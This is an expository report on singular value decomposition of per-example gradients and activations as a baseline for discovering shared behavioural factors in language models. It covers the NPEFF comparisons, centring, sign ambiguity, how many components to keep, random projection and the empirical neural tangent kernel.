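# Singular value decomposition of gradients and activations as a baseline for finding shared behavioural factors in neural networks

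## Shared behavioural factors and the search for them without labels

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard linear algebra operation that breaks a table of numbers into a sum of simpler patterns and ranks them by size. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks apply it to tables in which each row holds a network's gradients or activations for one input, both of which can be measured on any trained network. They hope that the largest patterns will correspond to recurring pieces of the network's behaviour. SVD has almost nothing to tune, and it mostly appears in the literature as a simple baseline for more elaborate methods to outperform. Published results conflict on how well it works.

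### Parameters, activations and gradients

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. With a suitable prompt, these probabilities can be used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2026) write "Review:", then a sentence from a review, then "Sentiment:", and compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the continuation.

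A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every review. SmolLM2-360M, a small model in these experiments, has about 360 million parameters. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular review, so they change with the input. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. In GPT-2 Medium, an older model of comparable size, the vector has 1,024 entries. The residual stream at the last token, taken at a chosen layer, gives a compact record of what the model has computed about a review.

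A gradient measures sensitivity instead. Pick one parameter, raise it by a tiny amount, and see how much the log-probability of "Positive" changes for this review. The ratio of the two changes, as the nudge shrinks to nothing, is the derivative with respect to that parameter. The per-example gradient collects the derivatives for all the parameters:

g(x) = ∇θ log pθ(y | x)

Here x is the review, y is the label and θ is the full list of parameters, so g(x) has one entry per parameter. Some researchers differentiate the training loss, which for next-token prediction is minus the log-probability of the correct token. During training, an optimiser uses gradients to change the parameters, but the methods discussed here keep the parameters fixed and use each gradient only to describe one example.

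*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an intuition for why gradients might show which inputs a model handles in the same way. If the model uses the same internal module on two inputs, the derivatives for that module's parameters may be sizeable and similar in both cases, while the derivatives for unused modules are near zero. The two gradients then point in similar directions. If the model uses different modules, the gradients may hardly overlap. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for similarity of mechanism, which seems fair, since modules may share parameters.

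According to *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025), early work on activations examined individual neurons, each of which is a single entry of an activation vector. The field moved towards directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries, after evidence emerged that one neuron often encodes several concepts. How to find the right directions without supervision remained an open question. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that methods that decompose activations describe the network through simpler functions of a different form from its own, and that these descriptions are hard to connect to the parameters that do the computing. Engineers need that connection to edit a model precisely. A direction found among gradients already has it, because it is a direction in parameter space, so one can add it to the parameters and observe which outputs change.

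### Behavioural factors

A behavioural factor is a part of a model that matters for how it processes a group of examples, usually ones with a recognisable theme. This concept assumes that a model's work divides into parts. Matena and Raffel make the assumption explicit in the 2023 version of their paper *NPEFF*: a network has a fixed set of learned sub-computations, each example uses only a few of them, and each sub-computation involves a consistent subset of the parameters.

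Some of their findings show what a factor might look like. One model in the 2023 version decides whether two questions are duplicates. For one item the method returned, the strongest examples were pairs that asked the same thing about two different places, such as the best eye hospital in Kolkata and the best in Pune. The model correctly marked them as non-duplicates. In an image classifier, the eight strongest examples for another item were all zebras, but striped fish, molluscs and lizards appeared further down the list, so "zebra" would have been the wrong name for the item.

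A decomposition returns components, each consisting of a direction and a coefficient for every example. Researchers read a component's top examples, those with the largest coefficients, and guess what the component stands for. This report uses "component" and "behavioural factor" as separate terms because a component may match a behavioural factor, blend several, or match nothing that the model uses.

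Factors can also act together. For the review "Beautifully shot, and I slept through most of it", both "Positive" and "Negative" are plausible continuations. Suppose one factor responds to praise for the photography and raises the probability of "Positive", while another responds to signs of boredom and raises the probability of "Negative". If together they lead the model to give "Positive" 30 per cent and "Negative" 70 per cent, the behaviour on this example is polygenic. On the review "A masterpiece", a single factor might account for the whole output, which would make the behaviour monogenic.

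Michaud and colleagues borrowed the terms "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics, where a single gene determines a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis and many genes contribute to a polygenic one. In their theory, the counterpart of a gene is a "quantum", an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that a model either has or has not learned. They looked for the distinction in Pythia, a family of language models of increasing size. They recorded the loss on about ten million individual tokens for models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embedding parameters. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, as expected if the prediction depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. They infer that most tokens are polygenic, and that some are more polygenic than others.

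The inference is indirect because it compares models of different sizes, whereas a decomposition concerns the factors inside one model. It also assumes that skills are discrete and that larger models simply add more of them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and note that without repeated training runs from different random seeds, an abrupt drop could be noise.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It grouped text passages by the activations or gradients of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then traced the computation behind individual groups. One group looked like a single skill, continuing a numbered sequence, but it involved two kinds of feature. General features for "the next number" combined with several narrow features that detect a repeated pattern, such as an "A3" earlier in the text followed by another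 "A", and carry over information from the "3". Together they predict "4". A second group, in which the model predicts the word "to", also contained two distinct mechanisms. These are only two examples from thousands of groups, so they show that a group can mix mechanisms but not how often this happens.

Polygenic behaviour matters for the choice of method because a procedure that puts every example into exactly one group can lose information. It might group the review of the beautiful, boring film under boredom and lose the praise. Michaud and colleagues assign each token to one group in their own procedure, but describe the assumption behind it as "likely unrealistic".

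### Why search without labels

Researchers usually study how a model handles a property by choosing the property first. For example, they collect reviews with and without sarcasm and look for a difference inside the model. This works well for sarcasm, but it cannot reveal properties that the researchers did not think to look for. Marks and colleagues object that such methods require people to "begin with the answer", and they expect many language model behaviours to be counterintuitive to humans.

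Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender and profession predict the label equally well in such data, so accuracy on it cannot show which of the two the classifier uses. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier identified profession with 61.9 per cent accuracy, while its outputs matched gender 87.4 per cent of the time. Marks and colleagues then listed the 67 internal features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, read the text passages that activated each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. They chose the features without using gender labels. They did know what bias they had planted, which makes the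 test easier than a real audit, but the procedure does not depend on that knowledge.

Someone must still interpret the results of a search without labels, and the zebra example shows that a plausible name can easily be wrong. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of their automatically discovered groups an important open problem. The choice of data also limits the search. A decomposition of ten thousand film reviews can only find factors involved in processing film reviews, and a factor that matters for only three of them will have little effect on the table.

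### One vector per example

The methods in this field differ a good deal in their machinery, but most of them share a form. There are m examples, and each supplies a vector of n numbers, either a gradient or an activation. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix with m rows and n columns. Michaud and colleagues, for instance, built one with 10,000 rows, one per token, and a column for every parameter of a model with 19 million. The method then looks for a modest number k of directions d₁, …, dₖ, each itself a vector of n numbers, such that a weighted sum of them comes close to every row:

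xᵢ ≈ cᵢ₁d₁ + cᵢ₂d₂ + … + cᵢₖdₖ

In this formula, xᵢ is the vector for example i, and cᵢⱼ is the coefficient of example i on direction j. Sorting the examples by their coefficients on direction j gives the top examples for that component.

The methods differ largely in the rules they impose on the coefficients and directions. K-means clustering, which assigns each example to the nearest of k group centres, allows exactly one non-zero coefficient per example and sets it to 1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large learned dictionary, allows a few non-zero coefficients out of thousands. Non-negative factorisation forbids negative coefficients, so components can add but never cancel. SVD lets every component contribute to every example with either sign, and requires the directions to be perpendicular. It can therefore give the mixed film review one coefficient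 for praise and another for boredom if its directions happen to line up with those two factors, which its rule does not guarantee.

The size of gradients is a practical obstacle. A matrix of 40,000 gradients from a model with 360 million parameters would contain about 14 trillion numbers. Researchers therefore shorten each gradient by random projection, multiplying it by a random matrix that roughly preserves the inner products between vectors. Activation vectors are short enough to use without projection.

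### SVD-G, SVD-A and the purpose of a baseline

Matena and Raffel introduced the names SVD-G, for the SVD of a matrix of per-example gradients, and SVD-A, for the SVD of a matrix of activations. They posted their paper in October 2023, revised it in June 2026, and published it in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. The paper is about a different method, non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF), which describes each example by a matrix instead of a vector. This per-example Fisher matrix measures how far small changes to the parameters would shift the model's entire output distribution on the example.

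The 2023 version includes neither SVD-G nor SVD-A. Matena and Raffel argued there that no existing method was directly comparable, so they adapted one, k-means clustering of activations from one layer near the output. They measured how closely the clusters resembled the NPEFF components, on a scale where 1 means that the two methods weight the examples identically. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average best match was 0.20 in one direction and 0.19 in the other. They warn that the measure is cruder for clusters, whose coefficients can only be 0 or 1. Even at face value, the result shows only that the two methods find different things, not which finds better ones. The 2026 version compares NPEFF with more methods, including gradient clustering, sparse autoencoders and the two SVDs, and reports weak results for both SVDs.

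A new method has to beat a baseline to justify its computing time, which varies widely among these methods. On the film-review task, with a single graphics card, Matena and Raffel needed 0.29 seconds to compute SVD-A, 174 seconds for SVD-G, 871 for NPEFF and 5,690 for a sparse autoencoder. Those times exclude collecting the vectors, which took under 0.004 seconds per review for activations and about 0.4 seconds for gradients. SVD-A is therefore fast at both steps. SVD-G requires the slower collection of gradients, and it also took longer than clustering the same gradients, which took only 5 seconds.

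SVD also helps locate the source of an improvement. SVD-G and gradient clustering both start from gradients, so if they recover different factors, the likely cause is the different rules they impose on coefficients and directions. A sparse autoencoder and SVD-A allow the same comparison because both start from activations. NPEFF differs from SVD-G in both its rule and how it represents each example, so either could explain a gap between their results. To separate these effects, Matena and Raffel ran G-NPEFF, a variant that keeps the non-negative rule but uses one gradient per example.

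## How singular value decomposition turns a stack of examples into factors

SVD writes a matrix as the product of three others:

M = UΣVᵀ

Here M is the stack of examples, with m rows and n columns. The columns of V are the directions, each with n entries and length 1, and all perpendicular to one another. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. U has one row per example, and its columns are also perpendicular and of length 1. The entry in row i and column j of UΣ is cᵢⱼ, the coefficient of example i on direction j. Matena and Raffel obtain the components of SVD-G and SVD-A by taking the columns of UΣ and V that belong to the largest singular values.

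Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, cᵢⱼ is the inner product of example i's vector with direction j, or how far the vector extends along that direction. The squares of all the examples' coefficients on direction j add up to σⱼ². The squared singular values add up to M's total squared length, which is the sum of its squared entries. Dividing σⱼ² by this total gives component j's share. The first direction has the largest share that any direction could have, the second has the largest share among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

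One way to find the directions is to compute MᵀM, an n × n matrix of inner products between columns. Its eigenvectors, the vectors it scales without turning, are the columns of V, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The eigenvectors of MMᵀ, the m × m matrix of inner products between examples, are the columns of U. Using MMᵀ takes less computation when the vectors have more entries than there are examples.

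### A worked example

Suppose four examples have vectors with two entries: (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each has squared length 5, so the total is 20. MᵀM has 10 in both diagonal positions and 8 in the other two. Multiplying MᵀM by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalues are 18 and 2. Scaled to length 1, the directions are (1, 1)/√2, which accounts for 90 per cent of the total squared length, and (1, −1)/√2, which accounts for 10 per cent.

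| Example | Vector | Coefficient on (1, 1)/√2 | Coefficient on (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |

For example 1, the first component contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the second contributes (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (2, 1). The first component is what all four examples have in common, and the second is a contrast between two types of example. Every example's vector is either (2, 1) or (1, 2), but neither of these is a direction that singular value decomposition finds. K-means with two groups would return them as its centres.

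### The best approximation and its limits

Keeping only the first component turns every row of the table into (1.5, 1.5). The squared error is 2, which is the squared singular value of the discarded component, and no other single direction gives a smaller error. Eckart and Young (1936) proved the general result in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, while studying tables of people's test scores. A matrix has rank k or less if all its rows are weighted sums of the same k directions. Computing the SVD of M and setting all but the k largest singular values to zero gives the closest such matrix to M in squared error. The error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values, and the solution is unique unless the kth and (k + 1)th singular values are equal.

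Under squared error, a row ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much. The examples with the largest values are usually atypical, so Matena and Raffel scale every gradient to length 1 before the decomposition.

The Eckart–Young theorem concerns the approximation as a whole, not the individual directions. Any k directions that span the same space can reproduce the same approximation with different coefficients. In the worked example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuild the table perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 on one of them for each example. SVD returns a different pair because it requires perpendicular directions in order of share. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) notes that when singular values are equal, their directions can be rotated within the space they span and still give a valid SVD. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when two singular values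 are close, a small change in the examples can rotate their directions substantially.

Eckart and Young asked when one could interpret the components as independent factors behind differences in people's performance. They suggested giving the same tests to a second group of people and checking whether the same test patterns emerged. For a language model, one could similarly decompose two separate sets of examples and compare the directions. If the directions differ widely, there is little reason to interpret them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both sets can give the same directions even when the process that produced the data used different ones. Examples 1 and 2 above give the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and so do examples 3 and 4, even if that process used only (2, 1) and (1, 2).

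A close fit with k components also does not mean that the examples differ in k separate ways. Points on a circle need two directions, although a single angle locates each point. In a well-known dataset of 88 fossil teeth, each with nine measurements, two components account for about 94 per cent of the variance, and four standard rules for choosing the number of components all give two. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) argues that these results have misled readers and that the teeth lie along a one-dimensional loop. The general point is sound, but the evidence for this loop is not strong. The loop appears clearly only under a distance that compares the angles of the vectors and ignores their lengths, and almost any cloud of points spread around the centre of a plane would look like a ring under that distance.

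### Centring and principal component analysis

The mean of the four vectors in the worked example is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a total squared length of 2. SVD now finds only one component, the contrast (1, −1)/√2, which accounts for 100 per cent of that total.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of a matrix after this subtraction, which statisticians call centring. Its shares are shares of the variance, the spread of the examples around their mean, whereas SVD without centring divides up squared distance from zero. A component with "90 per cent" can therefore mean quite different things in the two analyses. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, relate them through an identity. Writing M̄ for the centred matrix and x̄ for the mean vector,

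M̄ᵀM̄ = MᵀM − m x̄x̄ᵀ

In the worked example, x̄ has squared length 4.5 and there are four rows, so the mean accounts for 4 × 4.5 = 18 of the original 20, which is the entire first component.

People sometimes skip centring and ignore the first component, assuming it will be the mean. Kim and You show that the first direction must lie close to the mean when the mean's squared length is large compared with the gap between the variances along the most and least variable directions. The worked example easily meets this condition, with a squared length of 4.5 and a gap of 0.5. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that the first direction of the unembedding matrix was almost parallel to the mean row in the fully trained Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token and converts a model's final activations into scores for the next token. Its rows are weights,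 so the result does not automatically carry over to a matrix of activations or gradients.

Even when the first direction is the mean, discarding it can remove useful information. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a mean of (2, 2), and without centring their only component points along (1, 1). Centring turns them into (−1, −1) and (1, 1), but the only component still points along (1, 1), because the examples differ in how far they extend in that direction. Discarding that component would remove all the difference between them. Discarding the first component works when the examples barely vary along the mean. This seems to be common enough, as *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) found very similar results with and without centring.

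Whether to centre the data depends on the question being asked. If all the film reviews in a dataset rely on the same part of the model, centring may hide that part because it doesn't distinguish one review from another. Without centring, it can take up the first component, leaving the differences between reviews to the other components. Matena and Raffel define the two SVD baselines without a centring step. With 512 components, using one for the mean matters little, but it would matter a good deal to someone who planned to read only the first three.

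### Signs and the two ends of a component

Reversing a direction and the sign of every example's coefficient on it leaves M unchanged. SVD could therefore return the contrast in the worked example as (1, −1)/√2 or as (−1, 1)/√2, and nothing in the data favours either. In practice, the sign depends on how the SVD is computed. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for three of its four components. They also decomposed figures on alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries, and every entry of the first direction came out negative although all the figures were positive. According to *SVD-ViT* (2026), randomness in some algorithms and rounding in parallel computation can also change the signs.

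Bro and colleagues propose pointing each direction the way most of the data point. In outline, their method squares each example's coefficient, restores its sign, and adds up the results, then reverses the direction if the sum is negative. In the worked example, all four examples have the same sign on the first component, so the rule determines that component's sign. For the contrast, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the sign remains arbitrary. Bro and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, particularly with centred data.

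Examples 1 and 3 always fall at one end of the contrast and examples 2 and 4 at the other, whichever end has the plus sign. Most components have two ends of this kind. If every example has a positive coefficient on the first component, then every later component must have both positive and negative coefficients, because otherwise its column of U could not be perpendicular to the first. After centring, the coefficients on each component add up to zero, so the first component also has coefficients of both signs.

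To interpret a component, a researcher has to look at the examples at both ends. Suppose that reviews praising a film's pace have the largest positive coefficients on a component, while reviews complaining of boredom have the largest negative ones. Someone who read only the positive end might name the component "praise" and miss that it concerns pace. Examples at the two ends have coefficients of opposite sign but need not be opposite in meaning, and a reader may find a clear theme at one end and none at the other.

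Matena and Raffel deal with this by ranking the examples in three ways: from the most positive coefficient, from the most negative, and by absolute value. In one of their tests, an SVD component passes if the top 16 examples in any of the three rankings all have the same predicted label. Having three chances favours SVD, but a component is still unlikely to pass by luck. With two equally common labels, 16 random examples would all share a label about once in 33,000 attempts. The ranking by absolute value is the least suited to a contrast, since it mixes examples from the two ends. In the worked example, all four examples tie at 0.71 under this ranking.

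### How many components to keep

The first 50 components of an SVD are the same whether a researcher keeps 50 or 500, so changing k, the number of components kept, does not require a new run. In k-means, where k is the number of clusters, changing it generally produces different groups. For an SVD, the choice of k mainly affects how many components the researcher examines and any statistic averaged over all the components kept.

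SVD can produce at most min(m, n) factors, where m is the number of examples and n is the length of their vectors, because m vectors span at most m dimensions and an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions. The activations of SmolLM2-360M have 960 entries, so Matena and Raffel could give SVD-A only 960 components on two tasks where the other methods had 2,048 each.

The traditional way to choose a smaller number is to plot the singular values in decreasing order and look for an elbow, where a steep drop gives way to a gentle slope. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, explain why an elbow appears. The singular values of a pure noise matrix fill a continuous range up to a fairly sharp edge. In one of their illustrations, they add two real patterns, with singular values of 1.7 and 2.5, to a 100 × 100 noise matrix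 whose edge is at about 2. Noise inflates these values to roughly 2.29 and 2.9, so both lie above the edge, and the elbow comes just after them.

They then ask which components to keep to get as close as possible to the real patterns rather than the noisy data. For large n-by-n matrices, the best rule is to discard every singular value below (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.309√n σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. On the scale of the illustration the cut-off is 2.309, so the weaker pattern, at about 2.29, falls just below it. The pattern is real, but noise has distorted its direction so much that including it would tend to make the reconstruction worse. Someone looking for candidate factors to examine might reasonably keep it anyway.

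When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the cut-off at 2.858 times the median singular value for a square matrix, and at a smaller multiple for matrices that are far from square. For 60,000 film reviews with 960 activation entries each, their approximate formula gives a multiple of about 1.46. The rule assumes that the data consist of a few real patterns plus white noise, whose entries are independent and have equal variance. The entries of an activation vector come from the same computation and are unlikely to be independent, so the median singular value probably reflects structure as well as noise, and the threshold is at best a rough guide.

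Parallel analysis estimates the noise from the data instead. Horn introduced it in 1965, and *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a popular version from 1992. This version centres the matrix and then shuffles the entries within each column separately, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns. It repeats the shuffle, typically 19 times. It keeps the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest first singular value from any shuffle, then applies the same test to the second component using the second singular values, and so on until a component fails.

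In the worked example, the centred contrast has a squared singular value of 2. A third of all possible shuffles also give 2, because they line the two columns up perfectly in the same or the opposite order, and the rest give 1. Parallel analysis would almost certainly reject the contrast despite the perfect alignment, because four examples are too few to distinguish it from coincidence.

The method has a weakness that Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling does not remove the variance that a very large factor adds to the columns, so the shuffled singular values rise and smaller factors fail the comparison. To correct this, they subtract each accepted factor before testing for the next. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, finds that parallel analysis and its modern variants still struggle when strong and weak factors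 occur together or when the noise includes frequent extreme values. Jha replaces each entry with its rank within its column before shuffling, which prevents extreme values from dominating. Gradients may well need such protection, because Matena and Raffel had to rescale theirs to stop a few large examples from dominating.

Matena and Raffel gave SVD the same number of components as the other methods wherever the hard limit allowed, rather than using any of these rules. On film reviews, that number was 512. This makes the comparison simple, but it may put SVD at a disadvantage. If only 100 of the 512 components rose above the noise, the other 412 would lower the percentage that passed any test of whether they were meaningful, even if the first 100 were excellent.

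### Randomised SVD for large matrices

Computing a full SVD of a large matrix is wasteful when one wants only the first few hundred components. *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009) describes a faster approximate method. To find k components, one multiplies M by a random matrix with k + p columns, where p is a small safety margin. Each column of the product is a random mixture of the columns of M, and the strongest patterns in M show up in almost all the mixtures. One then constructs a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the mixtures. The product QᵀM has only k + p rows, so its SVD is quick to compute. Multiplying Q by the left-hand factor of that SVD gives an approximation to U.

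Halko and colleagues say a margin of 5 or 10 is often enough. With a suitable random matrix, the number of operations grows roughly as mn log k, compared with mnk for classical methods. The algorithm also reads through M only a few times, which saves more time than the reduced arithmetic does when M is too big for fast memory.

Randomised SVD and the random projection that researchers use to shorten gradients both multiply M by a random matrix. After random projection, the SVD is applied only to the shortened gradients, so its directions have only as many entries as those gradients. Randomised SVD uses M again to compute QᵀM, which gives directions with all n entries.

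## Decomposing per-example gradients

Most of the decisions that shape an SVD-G analysis come before the decomposition. A researcher has to choose which output to differentiate, which parameters to differentiate it with respect to, and then how to scale and shorten the gradients.

### What to differentiate

Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate, but a language model outputs many probabilities. Matena and Raffel use the log-probability of the model's most likely label, which can be computed without knowing the correct answer and concerns the answer the model actually gives. Michaud and colleagues differentiate the loss on the token that came next. When the model's top choice is correct, the two gradients differ only in sign. When it is wrong, the loss gradient shows how to make the correct answer more likely, which may involve parts of the model that had little to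 do with the answer it gave. Michaud and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. Matena and Raffel object that this restriction favours simple linguistic behaviours.

With only two labels, the choice hardly matters for SVD. Let p be the probability of "Positive" and z its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Then

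∇ log p = (1 − p)∇z and ∇ log(1 − p) = −p∇z

The gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions along ∇z, so they differ only in sign once scaled to length 1. Changing the sign of a row of M does not change MᵀM, so SVD without centring finds the same directions whichever label each gradient is computed for. Only the signs of some coefficients change.

But those signs can be misleading. Suppose moving the parameters along some direction raises the log-odds of "Positive" on every review. Under Matena and Raffel's choice, reviews the model labels "Positive" get positive coefficients on that direction, and reviews it labels "Negative" get negative ones. The component seems to separate two kinds of review, although the direction has the same effect on both.

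With more than two labels, the gradient of one label's log-probability omits some information. The labels' gradients, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. That is the only constraint on them, so the gradients for ten labels can span nine dimensions. For example, one of Matena and Raffel's tasks sorts questions into ten topics. Suppose the model's top choice for a question about selling diet pills is "Health", with "Business & Finance" some way behind. A factor that shifts probability from "Business & Finance" to "Education & Reference" without affecting "Health" does not appear in the gradient for "Health".

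*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) keeps every output by giving the matrix one row for each combination of example and output. Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so 1,024 examples would need 268 million rows. Lin reduces this to 655,360 by differentiating the 640 entries of the final residual stream vector instead, and correcting for the fixed matrix that converts them into token scores. Each component then has 640 coefficients per example. Lin found that a single pattern accounted for most of their size, and applies a further SVD to reduce them to one per example.

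In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) differentiate a measure of how far the model's output on one example is from its output on a randomly chosen reference example. This uses all the labels but still gives one gradient at a time. The gradient depends on the random choice, so they average over many reference examples when measuring how strongly a component affects an input. They also considered comparing each output with a uniform one, but expected this to favour components that produce unusually high or low values.

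### Which parameters, and on what scale

Matena and Raffel follow Marks and colleagues in leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, and the layer normalisation parameters, which rescale activations inside the network. They say they want to focus on the model's internal processing. Another good reason to drop the input embeddings is that two reviews could have similar gradients simply because they share words. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, and a review's gradient is zero in the rows for tokens it does not contain.

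The inner product of two gradients is a sum over parameters, so a layer with large derivatives can outweigh all the others. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, Lin found that the contributions of different weight matrices differed by orders of magnitude, and therefore analysed them separately. For Gemma, Lin analysed one weight matrix from each layer, again separately. This reduces the computation and shows where a component is located, but it cannot find a component that spans several layers.

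Scaling gradients to length 1 matters partly because a gradient's length depends on the model's confidence. If p is the probability of the predicted label, the formula above gives a length of (1 − p) times the length of ∇z. When the log-odds are equally sensitive on two reviews, a prediction made with 50 per cent confidence has a gradient five times as long as one made with 90 per cent, and counts 25 times as much under squared error. Scaling removes this imbalance but also removes real differences in sensitivity. A coefficient then measures only how closely an example's gradient lines up with a direction, not how much the output would change.

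### Shortening the gradients

At four bytes a number, 60,000 gradients of a model with 360 million parameters would take up about 86 terabytes. Matena and Raffel shorten each gradient to 16,192 entries, which reduces the total to about 3.9 gigabytes.

They do this by random projection. A dense projection matrix, with a random number in every position, would have 5.8 trillion entries, and projecting a single gradient would take as many multiplications. Marks and colleagues instead used a sparse matrix whose entries were −1, 0 or 1, each with a 32 in 30,000 chance of being non-zero. Matena and Raffel compute each of the 16,192 numbers by dividing the gradient into blocks of 506 entries, picking one entry at random from each block, giving it a random sign, and adding up the results. They make fresh random choices for every number, so each gradient entry contributes to about 32 of them. Even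 this matrix has about 11.5 billion non-zero entries, so they regenerate them from a random seed when needed instead of storing them. *Select or Project?* (2026) deals with the same problem by projecting the gradient of each weight matrix separately and joining the results.

Inner products roughly survive because the random signs cancel out. Let a be the list of random choices behind one projected number, so that two gradients u and v become a·u and a·v. Multiplying these gives

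(a·u)(a·v) = Σᵢ aᵢ²uᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢaⱼuᵢvⱼ

The sum over different entries i and j is zero on average because its signs are random. In the other sum, aᵢ² is 1 with probability 1/506 and otherwise 0, so the average is (u·v)/506. Summing over all 16,192 projected numbers gives 32(u·v) on average, so dividing by 32 estimates the inner product. For gradients of length 1 that are spread over many parameters, the typical error is about 0.01. The error is larger for a gradient concentrated in a few entries, because the number of projected numbers that include a given entry varies around 32.

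SVD's coefficients depend only on MMᵀ, the table of inner products between examples. Projection preserves these only roughly, so weak components can be lost. If all 60,000 gradients were perpendicular unit vectors, every squared singular value would be 1 before projection. After projection, at most 16,192 could be above zero, and the largest would be about 8.6 according to random matrix theory, purely as an artefact. A direction that 100 gradients shared exactly would still stand out clearly, with a squared singular value slightly above 100, but one shared by only two would be hidden among the artefacts.

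Matena and Raffel tested projected lengths from 128 to 65,536 on film reviews. The top 16 examples all had the same predicted label in 65.4 per cent of components at a length of 128, 69.1 per cent at 1,024 and 70.9 per cent at 65,536. They tested NPEFF, not SVD-G, and this measure could miss changes in individual directions. Still, the small differences suggest that 16,192 entries are plenty for the stronger patterns.

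### A kernel between examples and a map of sensitivity

MMᵀ is a table of similarities between examples, with entries g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ). Mathematicians call such a table a kernel, and when the gradients are those of a trained network's outputs, it is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Moving the parameters a small step η along g(xⱼ) changes the output on example i by about η g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ), so two examples are similar if an adjustment that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. Michaud and colleagues built a table of this kind for their 10,000 tokens, then converted its entries to angles and clustered them.

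The eNTK comes from a theory of training. If a network's parameters barely move during training, the kernel determines which function the network learns. The networks Lin studied do not meet this condition, so the theory does not guarantee that the kernel's leading eigenvectors correspond to learned features. Lin treats this correspondence as a conjecture to test.

The same SVD also describes the parameters, through

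MᵀM = Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table of the products of every pair of entries in one gradient. For any direction d of length 1,

dᵀMᵀMd = Σᵢ (g(xᵢ)·d)²

The quantity g(xᵢ)·d is the rate at which the chosen output on example i changes as the parameters move along d. SVD's first direction maximizes the sum of these squared rates across the examples, so the chosen output is, on average, most sensitive to movement along it. If the gradients are all scaled to length 1, sensitivity is measured relative to each example's own maximum.

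Dividing MᵀM by the number of examples gives the empirical Fisher matrix if the gradients are of the correct label's log-probability and keep their original lengths. The true Fisher matrix averages over all labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, and NPEFF uses its per-example version. Matena and Raffel note that the empirical version has several known limitations as a substitute for the true one.

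With two labels, the methods differ only in how much weight each example receives. If p is again the probability of the predicted label, the true Fisher matrix for one example is p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ, and the outer product of the predicted label's gradient is (1 − p)²∇z∇zᵀ. At 90 per cent confidence, the weights are 0.09 and 0.01. Scaling each example's matrix to the same size removes this difference, which would explain why NPEFF and G-NPEFF give nearly the same results on film reviews.

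The Fisher matrix also approximates curvature, which describes how sharply the loss bends around the current parameters. *LoRIF* (2026), a method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training data, uses a truncated SVD of stored, projected gradients to approximate this curvature.

### Finding the leading directions without storing gradients

Lin avoids storing the gradients. For 1,000 examples, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, Lin calculates that the full gradient matrix M would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Lanczos iteration can find the leading eigenvectors of MMᵀ without storing M. It only requires multiplying MMᵀ by a vector v, which has one entry for each row of M.

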